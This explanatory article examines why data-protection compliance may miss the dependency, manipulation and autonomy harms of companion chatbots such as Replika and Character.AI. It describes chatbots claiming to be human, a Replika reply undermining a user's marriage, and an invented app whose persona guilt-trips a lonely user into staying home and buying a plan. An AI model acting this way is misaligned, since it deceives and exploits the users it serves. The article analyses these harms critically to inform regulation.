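# Why data-protection compliance can miss the autonomy, dependency and persuasion harms of conversational AI

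## What are companion chatbots, and what does data-protection law ask of them?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system designed or used for a continuing, relationship-like exchange. People return day after day to the same character, which acts as a friend, confidant, partner or something like a therapist. Replika, from the Californian company Luka, gives each user one companion with a name and an avatar. Character.AI has a large catalogue of characters, many written by users. My AI is a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat.

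European regulators have often dealt with companion chatbots through data-protection law, which governs what an organisation may do with information about people. The central statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Critics object that a company could obey all of these rules and still run a service that makes people dependent or steers their choices.

### What the products have in common

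In 2026, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic in Paris, and BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, published a legal study of these three services. According to the study, companion chatbots generally remember what users have disclosed, mirror their mood, have a human-like design and are constantly available.

Mirroring means that a reply matches the emotional tone of the user's message. For example, a sad message gets a soft, sympathetic reply, and good news gets a reply with exclamation marks. The three services also let users adjust the character's personality, attachment style or mood.

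The human-like design starts with the language model, which can converse fluently on almost any subject. Companies add names, faces, voices and a human typing rhythm. Replika's users choose their companion's gender, avatar, voice and emotional style, as Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues (2024) note in *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, a study of the app's privacy documents. Some characters say they are human when asked directly. In *The Ticker Tape* (2026), the legal scholar Andelka Phillips reports asking two Character.AI characters, one of them playing Oscar Wilde, whether they were human in November 2026, and both said yes. A bot on another service, Nastia, answered that it was "not quite human".

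Companion chatbots answer at any hour, and some also start conversations themselves by sending push notifications. Piispanen and colleagues treat these unprompted messages as the core of Replika's design, because they make the exchange feel like a conversation with a person who has been thinking about the user.

Memory is the only one of these features that depends on a stored record of the individual. Mirroring can work from the message just received, and a warm or needy persona can come from one set of instructions that the company applies to every user, including new ones. Adapting output to information about the user is usually called personalisation, as distinct from personality, which needs no such information.

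### How memory works

A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations. It generates each reply from the text the app supplies, which has a maximum length called the context window. For a chatbot to remember a user, the software around the model must therefore choose which parts of their past exchanges to include in that text.

A typical system keeps the full transcript and also extracts short statements from it, such as "has a sister, Ana, who is in hospital" or "works nights". It then turns each statement into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The program that produces embeddings assigns similar lists to texts with similar meanings. When a new message arrives, the system computes an embedding *q* for it and compares this with the embedding *m* of every stored statement, commonly by cosine similarity:

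similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The system adds the few highest-scoring statements to the model's input, along with the persona instructions, the recent conversation and the new message. If the user writes in May that her sister has just rung, the statement from March about her sister Ana being in hospital scores highly and is added to the input. The model then generates a question about whether Ana is home yet, using that line of text rather than any memory of the March conversation.

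Past conversations can also affect later ones through training. Replika encourages its users to vote replies up or down, and a company can use such votes, or the chats themselves, to adjust the model's internal parameters. A company can find, correct and delete a statement stored in a database, but no one can look up what a given user contributed to training, because the effects are spread across millions or billions of parameters.

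### Who uses them

Among the dedicated apps, Replika has about 40 million total users and Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users, according to figures collected by SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and neither company gives one for the EU. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that 20.2% of adults in their UK sample had tried an AI companion. Nearly a third of them had done so only once or twice, while 28% of them, or roughly 6% of the whole sample, used one several times a week or daily.

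Much companion use, however, takes place on general assistants such as ChatGPT, which their makers sell for other purposes. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyses a survey of 467 British and American adults who use text-based AI socially. When asked to name their companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model and 19.7% a dedicated app. They spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with it, though the wide spread suggests that a minority of heavy users raises the average. The survey recruited only people who already used AI this way, so it cannot show how common such use is.

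About half of American adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults ever use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. One in five adults under 30 get emotional support from them, according to the Pew chart *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). British figures look similar. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 54% of UK adults use AI tools and that 12% of those users do so for conversation.

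Chatbot use is more widespread among children, but companionship is again a minority purpose. Eight in ten UK children now use chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Among users aged eight to seventeen, 9% use them for company or someone to talk to, according to the same research, as cited in Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of US teenagers have had casual conversations with a chatbot.

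Other surveys have found much higher rates. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites one in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship, four times Pew's share, and another in which 52% of US teenagers regularly did so. Gaps this large probably reflect differences in question wording more than any change in behaviour.

Personal and emotional use looks much smaller when messages or conversations are counted instead of people. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises a study in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and role play 0.4%. Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, classed 2.9% of conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive, from interpersonal advice to romantic role play.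 It says that it did not design Claude for emotional support. These percentages do not contradict the surveys, since someone who asks thirty questions about work and one about a divorce has sought emotional support, even though only one of their thirty-one messages was personal.

A conversation can also shift from one use to another. Axios's *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that long coaching or counselling chats "occasionally morph into companionship". Whether people speak or type seems to matter as well. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of turns in voice conversations, well above the share in typed ones.

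### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the duties described below are those that took effect in 2018. They also apply to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so being based in California does not exempt Luka.

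The rules apply to personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That covers nearly everything in a companion app. Replika's privacy policy, as Piispanen and colleagues read it in 2024, listed all messages, photos, videos and voice recordings, along with the user's name, birth date, pronouns, work status, purchases, device identifiers and location. Facts the software infers from the chats also count, as do embeddings if the company can tie them to an account. What a user writes about someone else, such as Ana's stay in hospital, is that person's personal data.

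Most duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. Replika's controller is Luka. A cloud host, or an outside firm whose model generates the replies, would usually be a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions under a written contract. If the outside firm also used the chats to train its own models for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that training.

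The controller needs a lawful basis before it processes personal data. Article 6 lists six, and different activities within one app can rely on different bases.

| Lawful basis | Where a companion app might rely on it |
|---|---|
| Consent | Optional uses, such as advertising based on the user's interests |
| Contract | Processing messages in order to return the replies the user signed up for |
| Legal obligation | Keeping payment records that tax law demands |
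| Vital interests | Giving emergency services a user's location when a life is in danger |
| Public task | Hardly ever, since this basis serves bodies with official functions |
| Legitimate interests | Detecting fraud and abuse |

In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the contract basis covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. The legitimate interests basis applies only if the company has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the user's interests and rights do not outweigh it. According to SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC, AI companies mostly rely on consent or legitimate interests to train models on user data.

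Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it requires a clear affirmative act, so a pre-ticked box is not enough. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, must keep the request separate from other matters such as the terms of service, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. A companion app that wants consent to train on chats therefore has to ask about training specifically, in plain words. It should let users who refuse keep chatting, because consent is not free if refusal brings a penalty. This consent covers the use of data, not the user's relationship with the chatbot.

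Articles 12 to 14 set out what people must be told. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, easy to find and in clear language, especially where the reader may be a child. When a company collects data directly from the user, Article 13 requires it to disclose, among other things, its identity, each purpose for using the data and its lawful basis, who receives the data, any transfer outside the EU, how long it keeps the data, and the user's rights, including the right to complain to a regulator. In practice this means a privacy notice at sign-up that explains, for instance, whether an outside model supplier receives the chats and how long the chatbot's memory lasts. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as text scraped from the web for training or a user's remarks about their sister. The company must then inform the person concerned and name the source, unless this would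 be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban also covers data from which such facts can only be inferred. People tell companion chatbots about their depression and engage in sexual role play with them, so an operator can hardly avoid processing this kind of data. To do so lawfully, the operator needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Legitimate interests and contract are not among the Article 9 exceptions. The realistic exception for a commercial app is explicit consent, which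 requires an express statement from the user.

Data minimisation, one of the general principles in Article 5, limits collection to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. If a companion chatbot is meant to remember birthdays, the company has a reason to store them. It would need a separate reason to record which websites the user visited beforehand, which the Replika documents also list. Under two related principles, the company may not reuse data for an incompatible purpose or keep them in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Article 5 also contains broader terms, such as fairness, whose scope is open to argument.

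When an online service relies on consent, Article 8 of the GDPR lets children consent for themselves only from age 16, unless a member state has set a lower age, which can't be below 13. For younger children, a parent must give or authorise consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify this. Companion apps also set their own minimum ages. When SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC tested them in December 2025 and January 2026, the minimum was 18 for Replika, 16 for Character.AI and 13 for My AI. Replika blocked the email address of a user who declared too low an age. My AI and Character.AI turned the user away but then accepted the same address with a higher age, though Character.AI required an extra step or cleared browser data first.

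A data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, is a written risk assessment that Article 35 requires before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article lists large-scale use of special-category data as one trigger, so a popular companion app can hardly avoid needing a DPIA. In it, the company must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to users, and set out measures to address them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the company must consult the regulator before processing starts. The UK regulator investigated Snap's DPIA for My AI, made provisional findings of infringement, and issued a decision in May 2024.

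Users have rights over their data for as long as the company holds it. They can withdraw consent at any time, which stops the processing that relied on it but does not make earlier processing unlawful. They can ask for a copy of their data, and the company has one month to answer, or three in complex cases. *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats* reports that one of its researchers sent Replika such a request on 28 March and had received no data by 10 August. Users can also demand erasure, for example when they have withdrawn consent and no other legal basis applies, or when the data is no longer needed for its original purpose. For a companion app, this covers the transcript, the extracted statements and the embeddings, so full erasure also removes the companion's memory of the user. Erasing what a model has learned in training is technically far harder.

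### Notice and choice in the United States

The United States, by contrast, has no general federal privacy statute for consumers, only narrower ones, such as the law on online data from children under 13. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act largely fills the gap. Under it, the commission can require companies to give notice of their data practices and to keep to what they have announced. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how this became the privacy policy, in which the company publishes its practices and the consumer reads them and decides whether to use the service. This model is usually called "notice and choice" or "notice and consent".

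State laws add further requirements. California's Consumer Privacy Act is the broadest, and 19 other states had passed privacy laws by the time King and colleagues wrote. The Californian act does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data and, unlike the GDPR, does not require them to have a lawful basis before they start. It requires a company to publish the categories of data it has collected over the past twelve months, their sources, the business purpose and the third parties that receive the data. Residents can then ask to see, correct or delete their data, opt out of its sale or sharing, and limit the use of sensitive information, and the company may not treat them worse for doing so.

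A companion app operating under this model can therefore use its users' conversations in many ways, as long as its policy discloses them. King and colleagues examined the policies of six companies that offer large general assistants (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out.

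## What is the argument that data protection looks at the wrong thing?

Critics of the data-protection approach do not need to accuse companion apps of hiding what they collect, because their objection applies even to a company that obeys every rule. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Companion chatbots can harm users by making them dependent, manipulating them or weakening their autonomy.
2. The features that cause these harms, such as a needy persona or a habit of agreeing, can do so while the company handles all personal data lawfully.
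3. Compliance with data-protection law depends on how a company handles personal data.
4. So a company can comply fully and still cause these harms.
5. Regulators and firms often adopt a compliance framing: they treat a chatbot as acceptable once notice, consent or another lawful basis, and the related data duties are in order.
6. So the compliance framing can approve a chatbot that harms people in these ways.

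The conclusion is fairly modest. It leaves open how many chatbots do this harm, and data protection would still matter even if it were true, since a leak of people's sexual confessions would be a disaster for them. The argument depends mostly on two premises. The first, that chatbots harm people without any misuse of data, needs to be tested with experiments. The second, that compliance depends only on how a company handles data, is a legal claim that lawyers disagree about, because the GDPR also requires fairness and an assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms.

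### What counts as manipulation, dependency and loss of autonomy

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. *Online Manipulation* (2018), by the same authors, calls it "hidden influence". Persuasion, by contrast, means giving people reasons they can examine.

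Suppose a user is about to cancel his subscription to a companion chatbot. If the chatbot replies that he has already paid until March, that is persuasion, because he can check the fact and weigh it. If it replies that it will be all alone without him, he has nothing to weigh, and the reply works only if he feels guilty towards a piece of software.

This second message is less clearly hidden, since he can read every word of it, but he can't see whether the company wrote the persona to keep subscribers. A definition of manipulation that requires concealment therefore doesn't fit companion chatbots well. In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo drop that requirement and define manipulation as an action that exploits vulnerability to serve the manipulator's own interest or an institution's.

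Their wording still implies that somebody acts on purpose, and with chatbots there may be no such person. Developers train models partly on which replies people prefer. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) point out in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that this can amplify shows of empathy and make it hard to assign responsibility for them. It is more useful to define manipulation as influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or bypasses their deliberation, whether or not anyone planned it.

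Dependency is easy to confuse with attachment. A user who is fond of a companion chatbot, looks forward to the evening's chat and would be sad to lose it is attached. Dependency requires both that the person finds the use hard to reduce and that it displaces other relationships or abilities. People rely on their glasses all day without harm because glasses don't displace anything. A hobby can crowd out friends, but it isn't a dependency if the person could easily give it up.

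In practice, attachment can be hard to tell from dependency. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term companion users, recruited from Reddit communities, in November 2025. One man said he reminded himself that he was addressing a language model and made sure he could "always put it down", but he also said that having to give it up would be "very tough". That could be attachment or a dependency he had never tested. Another participant acknowledged being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT: "I am not blind. I see that I am."

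Autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on beliefs and preferences that are their own. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes its loss similarly, as a reduced capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. The paper also distinguishes between serving what people want now and what they want for themselves on reflection. Its example is handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit. Likewise, an app that keeps a user chatting at two in the morning after he had decided to be asleep by eleven gives him what he wants at that moment.

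Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation undermines autonomy. Klenk and Hancock replied in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy needs its own evidence. This seems right for companion chatbots. A guilt-inducing message might get a user whose judgement is otherwise intact to subscribe for another month. Another user might lose the habit of deciding alone because a chatbot gave him good advice every time he asked, without ever manipulating him.

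Whether a user has been harmed also depends on what their situation is compared with. Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed if they end up worse off than they would have been either without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. By this definition, a lonely man whose chatbot cheers him up can still be harmed if a better-designed chatbot would have cheered him up without discouraging him from seeing his friends. The standard is demanding, and companies could fairly object that nobody knows what the better-designed chatbot would have done.

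### Who is vulnerable?

The law usually protects vulnerable people by listing the groups they belong to. The American law on children's online data, for example, covers those under 13. DiPaola and Calo think this misses how vulnerability works, because anyone can become vulnerable for a while, and a product can make them vulnerable. They imagine a man with no disability who is going through a trauma and drinking heavily. He belongs to no protected group, so if he becomes attached to a Replika bot, he gets no special protection.

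They call the wider problem socio-digital vulnerability. It means people's susceptibility to interference with their decisions, social life or sense of self when they are in environments that others have designed and filled with artificial characters.

Decisional vulnerability concerns choices such as what to buy or how to vote. DiPaola and Calo suggest that a companion company could encourage flirtation and then offer erotic chat as a paid extra late at night, when users are most susceptible. Social vulnerability comes from people's tendency to treat human-like machines as people. DiPaola and Calo borrow an example from legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, who imagined a robot vacuum cleaner that acts sad so that its owners will buy a software upgrade. Constitutive vulnerability concerns who a person becomes. One user quoted on Replika's website called her companion "a role model for me about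 how to be a kinder person".

The user in that testimonial welcomed the change, which shows how hard it is to tell a harmful influence on someone's character from a good one. DiPaola and Calo call constitutive vulnerability the more speculative part of their account. They also warn against believing everything technology companies say about their power over consumers, since those that sell advertising have an incentive to exaggerate it.

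European data-protection practice is less rigid here than their criticism might suggest. The EU guidelines on when a company needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) list children, employees, patients and the elderly as vulnerable, along with anyone in an unequal position with the company. A regulator could count the grieving drinker as vulnerable on that basis. But under the guidelines, his vulnerability affects whether the company must assess its data processing and doesn't limit how a chatbot may talk to him.

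### Does the harm need personal data?

If these harms came mainly from what a company knows about each user, rules on personal data would do much to prevent them. The argument therefore depends largely on the distinction between personalisation and personality. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) sets out this distinction for the Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit that works on data practices.

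Berrick and Gray's examples come from general assistants. Meta's assistant can record that a user is vegan and leave omelettes out of later suggestions, which is personalisation. OpenAI's nine voices for ChatGPT, including one described as "easygoing and versatile" and another as "animated and earnest", are examples of personality, and a user can hear any of them in the first minute. They write that human-like systems can raise risks of manipulation, over-reliance and emotional dependency "even without memory or data-driven personalization".

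A persona still requires some personal data, since the model has to process the user's message, but a clingy reply requires no more than a neutral one. A companion's constant availability, which no human friend could match, also requires no extra personal data. Teo and colleagues identify this availability as one of the features that foster heavy use.

Berrick and Gray list addictive experiences among the risks of personalisation, because tailored replies and notifications can strengthen users' bond with a chatbot. A companion chatbot that remembers the name of a user's late wife will probably seem more caring than one that has to ask. Limits on stored data might therefore weaken dependency without removing its cause. Berrick and Gray classify the risks but do not measure them, so their paper cannot establish how much personalisation contributes to dependency.

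### Three versions of the criticism

People who say that data protection fails users of companion chatbots can mean quite different things, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The weakest version of the argument is that the rules are good but regulators enforce them badly. Similar complaints were familiar before the GDPR existed. Koops (2014), in *The trouble with European data protection law*, called the law a "dead letter" with only a marginal effect on what organisations do, though he admitted that he was exaggerating. He argued that people cannot control their data in practice, because they would have to know which companies hold it, understand what those companies do with it and pursue each one separately. He remarked that the average internet user is not Max Schrems, the Austrian law student who received 1,222 pages when he asked Facebook for his data.

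The companion market offers some support for this claim. In her doctoral law thesis, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) found no public evidence of a DPIA by Character.AI, Anima or CHAI, although she thinks companion companies clearly need one. Companies have no general duty to publish these assessments, so some may exist. In any case, if poor enforcement were the whole problem, the answer would be bigger budgets for regulators, and there would be no need to look beyond data-protection law.

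A stronger claim is that compliance work has trained regulators and firms to look for the wrong things, even where the law would let them look further. In a Hoover Institution essay from the GDPR's early years, Elettra Bietti observed that much recent European case law concentrated on the criteria for informed consent and neglected questions such as how to minimise processing. Boine finds the October 2017 EU guidelines on DPIAs similarly narrow. Their examples of processing likely to need an assessment include hospital records, cameras that read number plates, employee monitoring and credit-rating databases, all of which involve surveillance, sensitive records or decisions about people. A compliance officer working from this list would probably ask who can see a companion app's transcripts, but might never ask how a user spends their evenings after four months of using the app.

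This claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The guidelines predate today's companion chatbots, and their criteria cover more than their examples do. Neither Bietti nor Boine measured what companies examine when they assess an app. If the claim is true, regulators could address much of the problem by issuing new guidelines, without new legislation.

The strongest claim is that data protection law regulates the wrong thing. Boine writes that most of the harms AI companions cause "are not a matter of personal data processing", a conclusion she reaches by going through the GDPR's main tools in turn. She first published this analysis in 2023, after posing as a man named John on Replika and Anima.

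Data minimisation and the limits on reuse do little to restrict Replika's use of data, because its stated purpose is to provide individualised conversations. Transparency helps only people who read privacy policies, and hardly anyone does. The accuracy principle might keep out children who give a false age, but a companion can harm users even when its data is accurate. Erasure reduces later targeting but also ends the user's access to the service. Boine considers the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) the most relevant tool, but the company writes its own, and an inadequate one may go unnoticed unless a regulator investigates.

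For example, in one of her own exchanges with Replika, she played John and said she might delete the app because John's wife disliked its romantic messages. Replika replied that it was surprising that his wife valued monogamy. A reply like that could hurt a marriage, and it would be hard to say which rule on personal data it broke. Such sessions show what the app could produce at the time, but not how often it did.

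Koops only partly supports this strongest view. He objected that data-protection law was trying to solve too many problems within one framework, which stretched it "to the point of breaking". He was writing about the draft GDPR, years before today's chatbots, and he did not argue that the harm lay in conversation. Still, he and Boine both recommend turning to other areas of law, which for Boine are consumer protection, product safety and liability.

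Teo and colleagues add that data protection struggles with companion chatbots in particular because safeguards such as consent assume a user who understands the facts and acts on them calmly. A companion works through feeling, so a user may share a secret or follow a suggestion out of attachment rather than informed choice. They also concede that there is still no developed theory of what makes a companion chatbot harmful, for whom and in which circumstances. This weakens the critics' position, because without such a theory a regulator who set the data questions aside would not know exactly what to look for instead.

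### Where the duties and the harms come apart

Regulating data is different from regulating influence, because two chatbots can handle a user's data identically and still influence him differently. For example, a user writes, "I'm going out with some people from work tonight." One chatbot generates a reply wishing him a good time, and another generates a reply about how quiet the evening will be without him. The difference in wording could affect his friendships, but it wouldn't appear in the companies' records of processing. Those records would look identical, because both companies processed the same sentence for the same purpose, on the same lawful basis, and store it for the same period.

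A defender of data protection can answer that generating a reply is itself processing, so a manipulative reply is unfair processing. This argument is reasonable under the GDPR's definitions, but it would require data-protection authorities to judge the content and tone of conversations, which is very different from checking retention periods.

A separate difficulty is that privacy notices and requests for consent mostly come at sign-up, when the user may not be vulnerable at all. It is also unclear whether anyone can consent in advance to the relationship that follows. Teo and colleagues use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that develop through the exchange, and they argue that existing laws mostly protect people whose vulnerability legislators could foresee. The chatbot's behaviour may change over time as well, and they cite OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can become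 less reliable in long interactions.

The GDPR has some provisions for change over time. Users can withdraw consent whenever they like, and a company must review its DPIA when the risks change. But these safeguards depend on someone noticing the harm. The user has to decide to withdraw, and the company has to treat growing attachment as a risk even when it increases revenue. The problem isn't limited to data protection, since Teo and colleagues direct much of their criticism about timing at the EU's AI Act. Most laws have difficulty with harm that builds up over months and can't be traced to a single event.

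Informing people better might not help much either. The users Eom and colleagues interviewed could often describe the risks very well, including flattery, dependency and the company's power to change the companion overnight, but they kept using their companions. Some set themselves rules, and many had given up on privacy. Because the researchers recruited in communities devoted to AI companionship, their sample was unlikely to include people who had understood the risks and quit. The interviews therefore show that some people keep using a companion despite knowing the dangers, but not how common this is.

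The last difficulty is that the law offers limited remedies to someone who has already been hurt. Under the GDPR, a person can have data corrected or erased, and a regulator can impose a fine or stop the processing. Article 82 also provides for compensation, including for distress, but only where the damage results from an infringement. Someone harmed by a company that has fully complied therefore has no claim under Article 82.

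Erasing a user's data restores privacy reasonably well, but it does not restore friendships the user has let lapse, and it can itself cause harm. Knox and colleagues note that relationships with AI companions have no natural end, and that Replika users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account. An order that stops an app from processing data can have similar effects on users who never complained, as it did for some adults after Italy's action against Replika.

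Other branches of law are not obviously better at repairing this kind of damage. Knox and colleagues point out that American tort law, which compensates people for wrongs other than breach of contract, gives little help to those who suffer purely emotional harm. The study by SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC likewise found that existing means of enforcement are poorly suited to psychological damage.

DiPaola and Calo would rather reduce the imbalance of power before anyone is hurt. They borrow the legal scholar Samuel Bray's distinction between harm rules and power rules. Harm rules penalise an injury or compensate for it, as when the law imprisons a robber. Power rules strengthen the potential victim or weaken the potential wrongdoer, as when the law requires late-opening shops to fit bulletproof windows. For AI companions, they suggest that companies could offer an upfront price instead of a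 subscription, so that they have less reason to prolong use. They also propose a duty to keep supporting features people have become attached to, and a right to sue when a company wrongfully withdraws a companion. They welcome stronger privacy laws too, since a company with less data has less to exploit.

### The full-compliance test

One way to separate the strongest claim from complaints about enforcement is to assume that a company meets every data duty and ask which harms remain. Those harms cannot be the result of poor enforcement.

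Hearth is an invented companion app, and its invented user, Tomas, is a 54-year-old surveyor who has moved to a new city after a divorce. Hearth checks that its users are adults. Its privacy notice fits on one screen, and Tomas reads it. The company relies on its contract with him as the legal basis for processing his messages, and it obtains his explicit consent for whatever he writes about his health and sex life. It asks separately whether it may train its model on his chats. He refuses, and his service stays the same. Hearth stores a short, encrypted list of facts for the companion's memory, sells no data and shows no advertisements. Its data protection impact assessment covers leaks, staff access and sensitive inferences, and a user can erase everything with one tap.

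The company has also written a single persona for all its customers. It instructs the model to be warm, take the user's side, say it missed him when he has been away, and ask another question whenever he tries to leave. At nine every evening, the app sends everyone the same notification: "I've been thinking about you."

In the first month, Tomas talks to his AI companion, Nell, for twenty minutes a night, and he sleeps better. By the second month, he answers Nell's nine o'clock message as soon as it arrives. In the third, a colleague invites him to a weekly pub quiz. He mentions it to Nell, the reply is wistful, and he stays at home. In the fourth, Nell keeps telling him how much she would love to hear his voice. Voice calls come only with the annual plan, so he buys it one night at half past twelve.

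In the fifth month he quarrels with his brother. Nell's replies support his version of events, as they would support anyone's, and he decides not to ring him. He now consults her about most things, including whether to apply for a promotion. In the sixth month he is spending three hours a night on the app, and he tries to stop. He lasts four days, and on the fifth he opens Hearth, finds a message about how lonely Nell has been, and apologises to her.

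| What happened to Tomas | Data duties Hearth met | Why the harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| He cannot cut down, and the app has replaced his evenings with other people (dependency) | Clear notice, valid consent, easy withdrawal | He knew how Hearth used his data and was free to leave, but he did not want to lose Nell |
| A show of longing led him to buy the annual plan (manipulation) | A valid contract, secure payment records | The company handled the payment correctly, and the pressure came from the persona |
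| He lets Nell's replies settle decisions he used to make himself (loss of autonomy) | Accurate stored facts, a right to see them | The facts about his brother were correct, and the replies simply endorsed his view of them |
| He has no friends in the city and is not speaking to his brother | Complete erasure on request | Hearth can delete the transcript but cannot give him back the six months |

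Memory made some of this worse. Nell could ask about the quiz or the brother by name because Hearth had stored those facts. Without those facts, the persona, the agreement and the evening notification would have worked the same way, though perhaps on fewer people or more slowly. If Tomas erased his account and opened a new one, the messages would be just as affectionate from the start.

An invented case can show that such harms are possible under full compliance, but not that they are common, or even that Hearth caused them here. Tomas was lonely before he installed the app, and he might have turned down the quiz anyway. A real investigation would need to compare users like him with similar people who used a plainer chatbot or none.

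A more basic objection is that the example is circular. It limits the data duties to notice, lawful basis, security, minimisation and users' rights, where Hearth does well. But the GDPR also requires processing to be fair, and a DPIA must address risks to people's rights and freedoms, which can go beyond leaks and staff access. A regulator might say that Hearth treated Tomas, a lonely man, unfairly by processing his messages to generate replies that discouraged him from going out, and that an assessment which overlooked this was defective. On that reading, Hearth never complied, and data-protection law could have punished its treatment of him.

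## Can a user consent in advance to an emotional relationship with a chatbot?

Tomas gave Hearth, the invented app in the full-compliance test, explicit consent to process whatever he wrote about his health and sex life. He had read the notice and nobody had rushed him, but his consent covered much less than what happened to him afterwards.

In *Murky Consent*, an article on American and European privacy law, Solove (2024) discusses the philosopher Heidi Hurd's idea that consent works "moral magic", turning what would be a trespass into a dinner party. But consent covers only what a person has agreed to, so a dinner guest still may not read the host's letters. Tomas agreed to let a company store and analyse certain sentences, but he never agreed to let its software make him feel guilty about going to a pub quiz.

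Hearth could answer that he knew he was installing a companion, and that companions are affectionate. That is a fair defence of the affection, but not of a persona that asks another question whenever he tries to leave, because Hearth didn't tell him about that at sign-up.

Suppose Hearth had asked him outright for permission to let the character influence how he felt and how he spent his evenings. The GDPR does not require it to ask this, because the regulation's consent rules concern data processing. Its conditions for valid consent are still a useful test of whether his answer would have meant much.

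### Applying the conditions of valid consent

Consent must be freely given. Under the GDPR's explanatory recitals, it is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw consent "without detriment". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adds that consent is invalid if the person feels compelled to give it. Tomas's consent passes this test at sign-up, since he could have chosen another app or none. Loneliness may have pushed him towards Hearth, but the company did not cause it, and a rule that lonely people cannot consent would exclude many of the people a companion might help.

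Six months later the answer is less clear. Imagine that Hearth now asks permission to train its model on Tomas's voice calls and promises that refusal will change nothing. Tomas has just apologised to Nell for a four-day absence. He may agree because he is afraid of disappointing her, especially if the request comes in her voice. Under the GDPR, consent is suspect where one side has much more power, which is why regulators rarely accept an employee's consent to an employer's demands. Solove complains that this caution is applied only to a few groups, such as children, employees and patients. An attached user is like the employee in that he can refuse but fears the consequences. A check at sign-up would miss this fear, because the attachment did not exist yet.

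Consent must also be specific, meaning it relates to a stated purpose. A regulator would probably accept "to generate your companion's replies" as a purpose, but it covers a clinging persona as well as a considerate one.

Users of general assistants may never reach a point at which the company could ask for their consent to an emotional relationship. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support from AI commonly starts by accident. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, and gets a sympathetic reply. They cite an analysis of posts in a Reddit community for AI companionship, which found that many members had not been looking for a companion. From the company's point of view, the purpose has not changed, because it is still processing messages to answer them. The company may need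 explicit consent if the user starts describing an illness, but not because the user has started to confide in the assistant.

The hardest condition to meet is that consent must be informed. Learning systems make this difficult even when consent covers only the use of data. Giannopoulou (2020), in *Algorithmic systems*, points out that a company often can't foresee what its model will do with people's data, so it can hardly explain this to them beforehand. With a companion chatbot, users would also need to know how months of conversation will affect them.

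*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), by Shi, Fang and colleagues, offers some evidence on this. In the study, conducted with OpenAI, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

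| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
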